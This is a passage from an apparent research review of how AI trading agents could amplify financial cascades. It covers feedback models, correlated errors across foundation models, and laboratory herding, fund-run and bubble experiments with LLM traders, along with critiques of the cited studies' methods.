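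Brunnermeier and Pedersen wrote about hedge funds and banks, but AI agents could enter their model as customers who all want to sell at once. In normal markets, more selling pressure attracts more buying from speculators. In this model, slightly more selling pressure can make speculators buy much less, because it tips the market into a high-margin state. If speculators were already close to their limits, the agents would not need a large share of the market to start a spiral.

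### Feedback through company value

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a form of feedback that needs no borrowed money. Their version of feedback strength is the ratio

r = φρβ / λ′

- φ is the share of institutions that trade using AI, from 0 to 1.
- ρ describes how much of the noise in those institutions' signals is common to all of them, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
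- β is the share of any gap between price and underlying value that passes into the underlying value in the next period.
- λ′ is the effective price impact, meaning how far an order moves the price once market makers have allowed for β.

The unusual element is β, the fraction of a mispricing that carries over into what the company is worth. Suppose a company's shares trade 10 percent below its worth. A low share price can make borrowing more expensive, reduce the value of collateral and damage confidence. With β = 0.28, the company's worth would then fall by about 2.8 percent. The pessimistic AI forecasts that pushed the price down would look more accurate than they were, and models retrained on the new data would become more pessimistic.

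In this model, losses in the worst cases are multiplied by 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, mostly from large US investors' quarterly reports of their holdings. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. If β is zero, r is zero and the multiplier is 1, whatever the values of φ and ρ. In that case, shared signals make prices more volatile, but the extra volatility does not feed on itself. Meng and Chen acknowledge that borrowing can create feedback in other ways.

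Several parts of this calculation are weaker than the formula suggests. β is estimated from how long prices stay away from a value based on analysts' forecasts, but prices would also do this if investors learned slowly. In the model, ρ is the weight on the common noise, not the correlation between two agents' errors. If common and individual noise are equally variable, that correlation is ρ², so an estimate of 0.60 means a correlation of 0.36.

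Meng and Chen's treatment of λ′ is odd. They define λ as price impact, so by the usual reasoning a low value should mean a deep market in which selling does less damage. In their model, λ falls as more institutions adopt AI, because market makers can partly predict correlated orders. They interpret this fall as a loss of market depth, and it raises r because λ′ is in the denominator. Their conclusion that risk grows faster than adoption depends on this step. If λ′ is held fixed, r grows in proportion to φ.

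The model also covers why institutions might converge on AI. Fund managers risk their jobs if they depart from the common strategy and do worse than their peers. As this pressure to conform increases, AI adoption can jump from a low level to a high one. Staff who rely on AI lose skill, so reducing the pressure to its earlier level would not restore the earlier mix of strategies.

### When agents defer to one another

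In the models above, agents respond to prices and news. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond directly to one another, for example by reading each other's output. Each agent's harm, which might be a trading loss, is

harm = shared shock + h × (average harm of the other agents) + individual part

where h, between 0 and 1, is how strongly an agent follows its peers. Solving this for the whole group multiplies the average harm by 1/(1 − h), the same form as the price feedback, so h = 0.5 doubles it.

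They measure the danger as the average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases. In their example, a shared shock of size 1 has a 3 percent chance of happening, and individual harm averages 0.15. Expected harm is 0.18, but the average over the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.75, even with an unlimited number of agents. With h = 0.5, that average rises to 1.5. Without a shared shock, a constant h raises the average harm but does not add a tail of much worse outcomes, because individual differences average out before the multiplier acts on them.

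The result changes if h, the degree to which agents defer to each other, varies. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and there is no shared shock, but agents defer to each other more in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee set h at 0.10 in calm periods and 0.60 in stressed periods, which occur 3 percent of the time. Average harm is then about 0.17 in calm periods and 0.375 in stressed ones, and the average of the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.29. The agents' harm rises together even though their models have nothing in common, so a rule requiring firms to use different models would not help.

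This result assumes that deference rises under stress, which no experiment has tested. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture and suggest repeating Hansen and Lee's trading experiment with less time to decide, or with conflicting private signals, to see whether LLMs then follow others more. The agents in the example do have something in common, because they all enter the stressed state at the same moment. In the scheme of Ross and colleagues, that would count as part of the shared environment.

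Separating the agents into groups that do not see one another helps only if the groups face stress at different times, and a market-wide panic would reach all of them at once. Even when they do face stress at different times, the benefit grows slowly as groups are added. In the illustration, the worst 5 percent of cases exceed the average by about 0.12, and dividing the agents among 16 independent groups reduces this to about 0.02.

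### What speed adds

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. In their model, investors choose whether to stay invested or run, and running pays if enough others run. AI investors have sharper information, draw on common data and act more quickly. A crisis happens when conditions are worse than some threshold, and the threshold is proportional to

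(1 − μ)p + μ

where μ is the share of investors using AI and p, which is below 1, is the smaller weight that other investors carry. If p is 0.5 and the AI share rises from zero to one half, the threshold rises by half. Conditions that the financial system would previously have survived can then cause a run. A summary of their argument, VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, puts the change in timing at minutes or hours for stress that might once have taken days or weeks.

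The formula s/(1 − g) does not include the length of a round, so with a fixed g, shorter rounds would not make a fall any larger. With g = 0.8, 90 percent of the fall takes 11 rounds, whether each round lasts a day or a minute. But g would probably rise if rounds became shorter, because new buyers need time after a large sale to notice the low price, find money and place orders. Suppose g would be 0.8 without these buyers, but a day between rounds lets in enough of them to halve it. Then g is 0.4 and the original fall grows by a factor of 1.7. If the rounds are a minute apart and the buyers don't arrive in time, g stays at 0.8 and the fall grows by a factor of five.

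Speed also leaves the authorities less time to respond. A central bank can lend stressed firms the money they are missing, but it first has to recognise the problem and agree on a response. Danielsson and Uthemann find that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities respond. They also think AI could steady the system, depending on how severe the shock is and what objectives the AI is given.

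### When shared reactions steady prices

It can be useful for agents to react quickly and in the same way. Suppose a company announces results that make its shares worth $90 instead of $100. If a thousand agents read the announcement correctly and sell within a second, the price reaches $90 almost at once, and fewer people buy at a price that is too high. The drop could look like the start of a cascade on a chart, but it stops at the right level. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, agents with accurate shared information kept prices closer to fair value, and a shared false story reversed the effect.

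The agents' reaction when the price falls without any news matters most. Suppose each 1 percent fall in the market from the earlier examples forces borrowers to sell $4 million of shares, so g is 0.8 and a 2 percent shock becomes a 10 percent fall. If AI agents buy $3 million of shares for each 1 percent fall, net selling is only $1 million, g is 0.2 and the total fall is 2.5 percent. If they instead sell another $0.5 million for each 1 percent fall, g is 0.9 and the total fall is 20 percent.

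When prices fall, agents will tend to buy if their estimate of value comes from something other than the price, such as company accounts. An agent that treats the falling price as evidence of bad news will lower its estimate too, and may never see a bargain. That inference can be reasonable for a single agent, since other sellers may know something it doesn't, but it removes a buyer when buyers are needed.

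An accurate estimate is also not enough if the agent cannot act on it. The speculators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example know the share is worth $120 while it sells for $94, but they cannot borrow enough to buy more. Risk overlays put similar limits on many AI agents. An agent that follows one of the rules in Kohli's model might correctly buy early in a fall, then halve its risky holdings when the client's loss passes 15 percent.

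Even well-informed buying can be too strong. In the equation for the gap, a k between 0 and 1 brings the price steadily towards fair value, but a k above 1 makes it overshoot. If k is 1.5, a share that is $20 too cheap becomes $10 too expensive, then $5 too cheap. If k is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, so agents that all know the fair value would still push the price further from it with every trade.

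## How alike foundation models are: tests of their answers and trading decisions

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms, can do harm even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

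If both firms use the shared ranking, the second firm always gets that ranking's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often have a different favourite who is still available and is on average a better hire. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the algorithm. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings, two firms hire people worth an average total of 2.48 with their own rankings and 2.47 with the shared algorithm. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off.

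The loss in this example is below 1 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not pose a grave risk in that model. It does not establish how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms that adopt the algorithm receive exactly the same advice. AI trading agents may run on different foundation models, so how alike those models are matters for markets.

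### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers look at the questions both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

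Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics go with higher agreement. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared company. On Hugging Face, the three effects were of similar size.

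Random picking is too low a standard, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because two models with nothing in common can choose the same wrong answer if it is tempting enough. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter standard for 38 models from 20 providers. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same question, then checked whether the pair shared more mistakes than that. Pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts had a similar structure, judged by how well a program could compress them together, shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. When they used this measure to pick varied groups of five models, majority votes were wrong on 11.4 questions per 100, compared with 12.7 for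 equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because the 20 providers' models offer little variety.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether likeness grows with capability. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Two unrelated models that are each right on 80 percent of ten-option questions would agree about 64 percent of the time. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, κ is 0.30. A κ of 0 means no more likeness than chance would produce, and 1 means identical answers.

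Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its band. On both test collections, κ rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Question difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. If strong models' remaining mistakes clustered on trick questions, κ would rise without the models converging, but κ was only slightly higher on harder questions.

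Tests from 2026 mostly confirm that models from different companies share mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and as Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, on 6 of 12. By chance, the wrong answers would match 27 to 38 percent of the time. The samples are tiny, and the Opus result could be luck. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was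 right on 98.4 percent.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested 12 models on common-sense traps, seems to contradict the link between capability and similarity, but its measure would make weak models look more alike even if their failures were unrelated. The five pairs with the most similar failures were all weaker models with public weights, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. The test measured similarity as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed, with no correction for how often each model fails. By that measure, two models with unrelated failures score 0.43 if each fails 60 percent of questions, and 0.05 if each fails 10 percent.

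### Forecasts and investment calls

Trading is closer to forecasting than to taking an exam, because it involves judgement about an uncertain future. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

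The 0.77 correlation exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who made up unrelated numbers between 20 and 40 percent, for events that happen 30 percent of the time, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.98. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research that may have calculated them differently.

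Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoided this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, although they were made by three different companies, one of them Chinese. Grok 4 and a model that the researchers had trained specially for forecasting gave more distinct forecasts. The researchers then searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among the five models. The best mix took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The test had too few questions to measure these differences precisely.

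In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock in calm markets, all three calls were Buy 97 percent of the time. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. A majority vote was right about the next month's direction 59.9 percent of the time, and Zhang calculates that three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent.

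These numbers cover only the days on which all three models made a call, and Zhang does not count a Hold as a call. Sells made up 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's calls overall, compared with 1.8 percent of Claude's. Since the three models agreed almost every time they all made a call, many of DeepSeek's Sells must have come on days when another model made no call, and the 97 percent leaves out those disagreements. The error correlation adds little to the agreement figure, because three Buys on the same stock are always right or wrong together.

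In Zhang's data, all three models still recommended buying 95.6 percent of the time when the Nasdaq-100 had dropped over the previous month. Orders based on those recommendations would have supported prices. But the sample contains only one severe sell-off, and agents with risk overlays might have had to sell whatever the model recommended.

Models differ more when the task leaves room for preference. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Llama each filled in an investor questionnaire 100 times. GPT scored as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two as moderate ones, with Llama the most cautious. Their investment horizons were nearly the same, and only 7 of the 300 completed questionnaires gave a horizon of five years or less. In *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025), twelve LLMs built portfolios within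 single industries. All of them gave diversification as a reason for their choices but applied it differently, so two such agents could give clients the same explanation and still send different orders.

### The trading panel

Ross and colleagues tested trading decisions directly by giving seven LLMs the same 64 invented market situations, which varied in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to each situation five times, and the researchers averaged the five trades. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating its trades to the price gap and kept the residuals. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals of each of the 21 pairs of models.

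Ross and colleagues measured capability by Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and by MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Pairs of models with higher average capability had more strongly correlated residuals. Capability and shared provider together explained 47.5 percent of the variation between pairs with Elo and 58 percent with MMLU-Pro. A shared provider made no significant difference on its own. The correlation floor was 0.010, and the variance for a single model was 0.021. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large group of such agents would be equivalent to only about two independent decision-makers.

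The evidence on capability is weaker than these figures make it look. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one model that trades erratically lowers six correlations at once. The reported p-value of 0.001 treats the 21 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only seven models. Tieman and Markou had the same problem with 703 pairs and handled it by repeatedly resampling the models instead of the pairs. Even with 38 models, the association they found was distinguishable from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks when each was tested separately. Ross and colleagues report no such check. They could shuffle the capability scores among their seven models and count how often a random assignment predicts the correlations as well as the true one.

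The models are also mostly small. Ross and colleagues list eight for their experiments, including Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the eight score about 35 percent on MMLU-Pro and the other six score between 72 and 88 percent, so the trend may largely reflect the difference between pairs that include a very weak model and pairs that don't. A model that misunderstands the situation will trade haphazardly, and its residuals will not match any other model's. This would link similarity to capability even if good models do not become more alike as they improve. The two capability measures also rank GPT-5.4 nano differently, with the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score of the eight but the third-highest Elo.

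The result on providers is weaker still. The list has two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, and only a very large effect would show up in so few. Kim and colleagues, who had thousands of pairs, did find that models from the same company agree more on wrong answers.

Residuals can also be correlated for reasons other than shared mistakes. The fitted line removes only the response to the price gap, but the situations also varied in trend, volatility and analysts' views. If all the capable models traded smaller amounts when volatility was high, as a careful investor might, that shared response would make their residuals correlated, and weak models that did not respond to volatility would appear more independent. The same would happen if models limited the size of their trades when the gap was very large, because a straight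 line cannot capture that. To separate these reactions from shared mistakes, the researchers would have to fit each model's trades to all the information it was given.

That distinction matters less for cascades than for judging the models. If agents all sell when prices trend downwards or volatility rises, they push the price down whether or not each decision was sensible. But a single correlation cannot show whether the models' shared reaction to a downward trend was to sell or buy.

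Averaging five responses also removes much of the randomness in each one, which makes the models look more alike than individual agents would be. If the random part of a single response varies as much as the model's typical residual, a correlation of 0.48 between averages would correspond to about 0.29 between single decisions. The limit on the effective number of decision-makers would then rise from about two to about three and a half. Ross and colleagues do not report how much the five responses differed.

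### Agents that see the market in the same way

Tests of answers and trades can miss a deeper kind of likeness. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, divide a trading agent into one part that turns raw market data into a set of features, called a representation, and another that turns those features into a forecast:

forecast = weights × features(market data)

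Two agents can use the same features but weight them differently. Suppose both reduce the market to the recent trend and the tone of the news, but one relies mainly on the trend and the other on the news. They will often disagree in normal times. In a crash, the trend and the news both turn bad, so both agents sell. Neither detects that standing offers are disappearing, because neither has a feature for market depth.

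Qiu and Han prove an upper bound on the difference between two agents' forecasts. One term of the bound grows with the difference in the agents' weights and the other with the difference in their features, so similar features reduce the room for disagreement but do not remove it. Based on this, they hypothesize that markets become fragile once the average difference in features falls below some threshold, well before the agents are identical.

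Qiu and Han propose an experiment with two groups of agents, one with similar features and one with varied features. Forecasts would differ by the same amount within each group in calm markets, and the experiment would then subject both groups' markets to large shocks. Qiu and Han predict that the group with similar features would trade more in step and suffer larger crashes. They describe the design in detail but give no results, and their agents are small, generic neural networks, not LLMs. If their hypothesis holds, tests run on ordinary questions will underestimate how alike agents are in a crisis.

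Ross and colleagues say one possible explanation for their results is that LLMs develop similar internal representations of the world as they become more capable, but they note that other researchers have recently challenged this idea.

### What makes copies of one model differ

Many agents will run on the same model. Two copies can differ only because of randomness in how the model writes its answer, the instructions and data each receives, or further training.

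Developers control the randomness with a setting called the sampling temperature. At a higher temperature, the model more often picks a less likely next word, so the same question can get different answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Each model's average answer was also off, and the average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65. This correlation was no higher within a model family than between families.

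In a market, this kind of randomness would make individual orders differ without changing whether the group as a whole tends to buy or sell, because the random parts of many orders mostly cancel and the shared error does not. Rewording the prompt may not help much more. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research by Wu and others in which changing the temperature and prompts did not restore variety to a single model's output, and training on human feedback reduced it further.

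Agents also know different things about their clients, which should lead to different portfolios, but how much it does depends on the model. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested investment advice to a range of clients and found that GPT-4o tailored its recommendations the most, while models in the GPT-5.4 family gave different clients more similar portfolios. Letting the models search the web made each portfolio more diversified, but it also shifted the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations towards a common set of current products. Kohli's assumption that the individual client accounts for 40 percent of the variation in agents' views may therefore be too high for some models and too low for others.

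Shared data can make even different models converge. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models rated stocks from analysts' reports, and their ratings became more alike when the prompt included the analyst's own rating. Both the models and the analysts were right about one time in three. If models follow their input this closely, two copies of one model could diverge when given different private research. None of these experiments gave copies of one model conflicting private research and measured how far their trades diverged.

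Fine-tuning, or further training on a specialised task, is the most promising source of difference between models, though the evidence comes from a single model. In the test by Aitchison and colleagues, the forecasting model that differed from GPT-5 and Gemini was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had fine-tuned on other forecasting questions. They did not test the original gpt-oss-120b, so the difference may come from the underlying model and not from the fine-tuning. They also did not compare two copies fine-tuned on different data, as two funds would have if each trained the same model on its own records.

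## Laboratory experiments with AI traders

Researchers can measure herding in the strict sense in a laboratory because they hand out the private information themselves. Economists have run such experiments on people for decades, and several groups have now rerun them with LLMs instead.

### The herding experiment

Hansen and Lee used AI traders to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 professionals from financial firms in London. Eight people at a time traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and the price started at 50. A trader could receive a white signal, which pointed to 100, or a blue one, which pointed to 0. Each signal was right 70 percent of the time.

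Before learning whether their signal was white or blue, everyone stated whether they would buy one unit, sell one unit or not trade in each case. A computer then picked one person, revealed that person's signal and carried out the matching decision. The others saw the trade but not the signal behind it. A market maker adjusted the price, and the next of eight rounds began. Because people committed to both decisions, the researchers could see directly whether someone would ignore a signal.

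The experiment had two versions, both taken from Avery and Zemsky's theory. In the known-event version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so following one's own signal is always the profitable choice. In the hidden-event version, the market maker sees only a 15 percent chance that anything has happened, so the price lags behind what the traders know and following the crowd can be profitable.

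Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta, and Nova Pro from Amazon. Each model played all 32 traders, and every agent could see its own earlier decisions and reasons. The table shows the percentage of decisions of each kind, averaged across the four models. A cascade trade is one the trader would make regardless of the signal.

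| Decision | Known event: people | Known event: AI | Hidden event: people | Hidden event: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, white or blue | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Cascade trade | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trade against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

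The AI agents followed their signals more often than the professionals did, and they never herded. Even their cascade trades in the known-event version all went against the majority of earlier trades.

### Why the agents ignored the crowd

In the first six rounds of one hidden-event session, traders made four purchases and one sale, and once chose not to trade. The price had reached 62. Most of the buyers had presumably seen white signals, so a trader who knew that the event was real should have valued the asset at about 92 before seeing a signal. A white signal would raise that value to 96 and a blue one would lower it to 83. Both values were above 62, so buying was the best choice with either signal.

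Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on white and 30 on blue. These figures are just the signal's accuracy multiplied by 100, and they leave out the six earlier trades. It therefore chose to sell on blue, expecting to make about 32, when the correct expectation was a loss of about 21.

Hansen and Lee found that following the crowd was the most profitable choice in 37 percent of the hidden-event decisions, but the agents never chose it. The professionals took such opportunities in only about 4 percent of their decisions.

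The same habit explains much of the gap between 61 and 97 percent. In the known-event version, two purchases in a row take the price to 84. An agent that values the asset at 70 or 30 will then sell on either signal, which counts as a cascade trade against the crowd. In the hidden-event version, the price passes 70 only when purchases outnumber sales by six, which rarely happens in eight rounds. The price usually stays between the agent's two valuations, so the agent buys on white and sells on blue and appears disciplined, although it reasons no better than in the known-event version.

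Hansen and Lee also had Claude 3.7 classify the written explanations. In 63 percent of those from the hidden-event version, the model said it valued the asset from the signal alone, and fewer than 10 percent mentioned the trading history or the trend. Llama 3 was the exception, mentioning the trend or history in 31 percent of its explanations, yet it followed its signal in every decision. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice.

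Results also varied widely between models. In the known-event version, Llama 3 followed its signals 98 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 did so 71 percent of the time. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 followed theirs only 38 and 37 percent of the time, less often than the professionals, mostly because they often declined to trade on one of the colours. Each model made 256 decisions per version, but its copies faced the same prices in the same 32 rounds, so the evidence is weaker than 256 independent decisions would provide.

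### What changed the agents' behavior

Hansen and Lee told the agents first that the experimental currency was worthless and then that one unit was worth a million pounds, and the hidden-event results barely changed. Asking the models to act as a professional trader or a typical human being also had little effect.

The agents did herd when Hansen and Lee added a note to each round stating whether theory recommended buying or selling regardless of the signal. Cascade trades rose from 0 to 59 percent of hidden-event decisions, and the average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 made cascade trades 88 percent of the time. Nova Pro made none, because it usually responded by trading on one signal and not trading on the other.

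Hansen and Lee present the note as a stand-in for the tuning that a trading firm would do to raise profits. The comparison is generous, because a firm cannot know when the crowd is right. The 59 percent figure shows that most of these models will herd when instructed to, but not that a profit-seeking agent would work out on its own when to herd. The figure may also be too high, because for three of the four models the note recommended herding in every round except the first (87.5 percent of decisions), while by the paper's formulas herding is not yet profitable after a single trade.

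Hansen and Lee then simulated longer markets of 100 rounds, 1,000 times, in which traders showed each type of behavior as often as the agents had. Prices approached the true value faster with AI agents than with people. Agents that had the note usually did even better. In a few runs, however, they herded on early signals that were wrong, and the price could end up almost 100 away from the true value.

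Another variation replaced white and blue with colours that carry a meaning in finance, green for good news and red for bad. The agents then followed their signals 98.5 percent of the time in the hidden-event version. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours and explained the reversal in the instructions, the figure dropped to 51 percent.

That average combines very different reactions. Claude 3.5 bought on bad news and sold on good news every time. Llama 3 often bought on either colour, and some of its explanations treated green as encouraging although the instructions defined it as bad. Nova Pro mostly kept following its signals, and Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, traded as before. If a familiar indicator changed its meaning in a crisis, every agent built on a model like Claude 3.5 might make the same wrong trade without copying the others.

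### What the herding experiment leaves out

The computer draws each trader's signal independently, so the experiment tests whether traders copy one another but not how they respond to a shared signal. Agents that all relied on one model's reading of a news story would share its mistakes, and an agent that follows its signal 97 percent of the time would trade on nearly all of them.

Hansen and Lee state that they do not study shared models. They also accept that markets could become more correlated if investors use AI to judge whether news is good or bad. Their experiment leaves out this step by using coloured signals.

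Haoyang Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who discussed Hansen and Lee's paper at a conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI agent, since almost everything it can read is public. Liu also noted that the human results date from before 2009 and that people may trade differently now.

Liu suggested that the agents may have acted independently because of their training. AI companies pay finance professionals to help train their models, and those professionals may have taught the models not to herd. If so, the result would depend on training choices that could change with the next version. Liu accepted that AI had not increased herding in the experiments, but wondered whether they were more convincing as a study of human bias in machines than as evidence about financial stability.

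The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI companies have since replaced them several times. Newer models might make better use of the trading history, which would mean more herding in this market.

### Runs on a fund

Nobody in Hansen and Lee's market loses by holding an asset while others sell, but investors who stay in a fund during a run pay part of the cost of everyone else's exit. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI investors behave during such a run.

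Their fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must decide at the same time whether to redeem. An investor who redeems gets 1 immediately. To raise that money in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25. An investor who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number of people who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. With θ = 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody redeems and 0.72 if the other 29 all do. It beats redeeming only if 13 or fewer of the others leave. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.76 staying is.

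Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. One kind used Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Each learner played the game 500,000 times and kept a running estimate of each choice's payoff, giving 90 percent weight to the old estimate and 10 percent to the latest payoff. In the basic game, all 30 learners redeemed when θ was below 0.56 and stayed invested when it was above.

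The researchers then added default risk by having the fund pay 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The learners began to redeem together even when the fund was strong, at values of θ up to about 0.85.

This happens because of how a learner updates its estimate of the payoff from staying. At θ = 0.8, that estimate hovers around 1.6, the average payoff if the others stay too. Each default cuts it by a tenth, so five consecutive defaults take it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Five in a row is unlikely at any given moment but will happen sooner or later in a long training run. After that the learner redeems, so it rarely sees the good payoffs that would correct its estimate. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

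A default also affects every learner that stayed, so they all learn the same bad lesson at the same time. When Anand and colleagues raised the payoff in a default from zero to 0.75 while keeping the average payoff the same, the learners no longer redeemed in cases where staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed these mistaken redemptions.

The other kind of investor was an LLM, DeepSeek's R1, to which the researchers sent 30 separate requests with identical instructions. The LLM investors all redeemed when the fund was weak and all stayed when it was strong. Default risk made almost no difference because they compared average payoffs. Between the two thresholds, they split. At θ = 0.55, some predicted that the others would stay and stayed too, while others assumed that half would leave, or guarded against the worst case, and redeemed. Although Anand and colleagues had set the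 randomness of the answers to its minimum, tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make identical copies reason differently.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank, traces the split to economic theory, which allows both a full run and no run in this range and gives no reason to expect one over the other. The LLM investors had such a reason when each saw its own private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All of them expected the others to redeem below some cutoff, and they adopted nearly the same cutoff themselves. They still acted differently when their estimates fell on different sides of it, as at θ = 0.55, where 14 stayed and 16 redeemed.

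These LLM results come from only three rounds with a single model, and they changed with the wording. When Anand and colleagues left out the fund and described only the payoffs, fewer LLM investors redeemed. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious when money is mentioned. The trial-and-error learners are closer to the crypto bots that learn from past prices than to agents built on a chatbot, and the danger with them comes from a shared history of losses.

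### Markets that can form bubbles

A bubble matters for cascades because it leaves the price far above anything that would support it. Two groups have rerun a classic bubble experiment in which six participants advise pension funds by forecasting a price for 50 rounds. The price depends on their forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend per round and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. The asset is worth 60, because 60 invested at 5 percent also earns 3. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so an optimistic forecast nearly comes true. Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price, and nothing for a forecast that is off by 7 or more.

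Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran a version of this market with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They estimated how much of the last price change each participant expected to repeat. People expected about two thirds on average (0.67), GPT-4 agents expected a similar share, and GPT-3.5 agents expected more. Prices in the GPT-4 markets nonetheless quickly settled slightly above 60, while prices in the GPT-3.5 markets swung widely and slowly.

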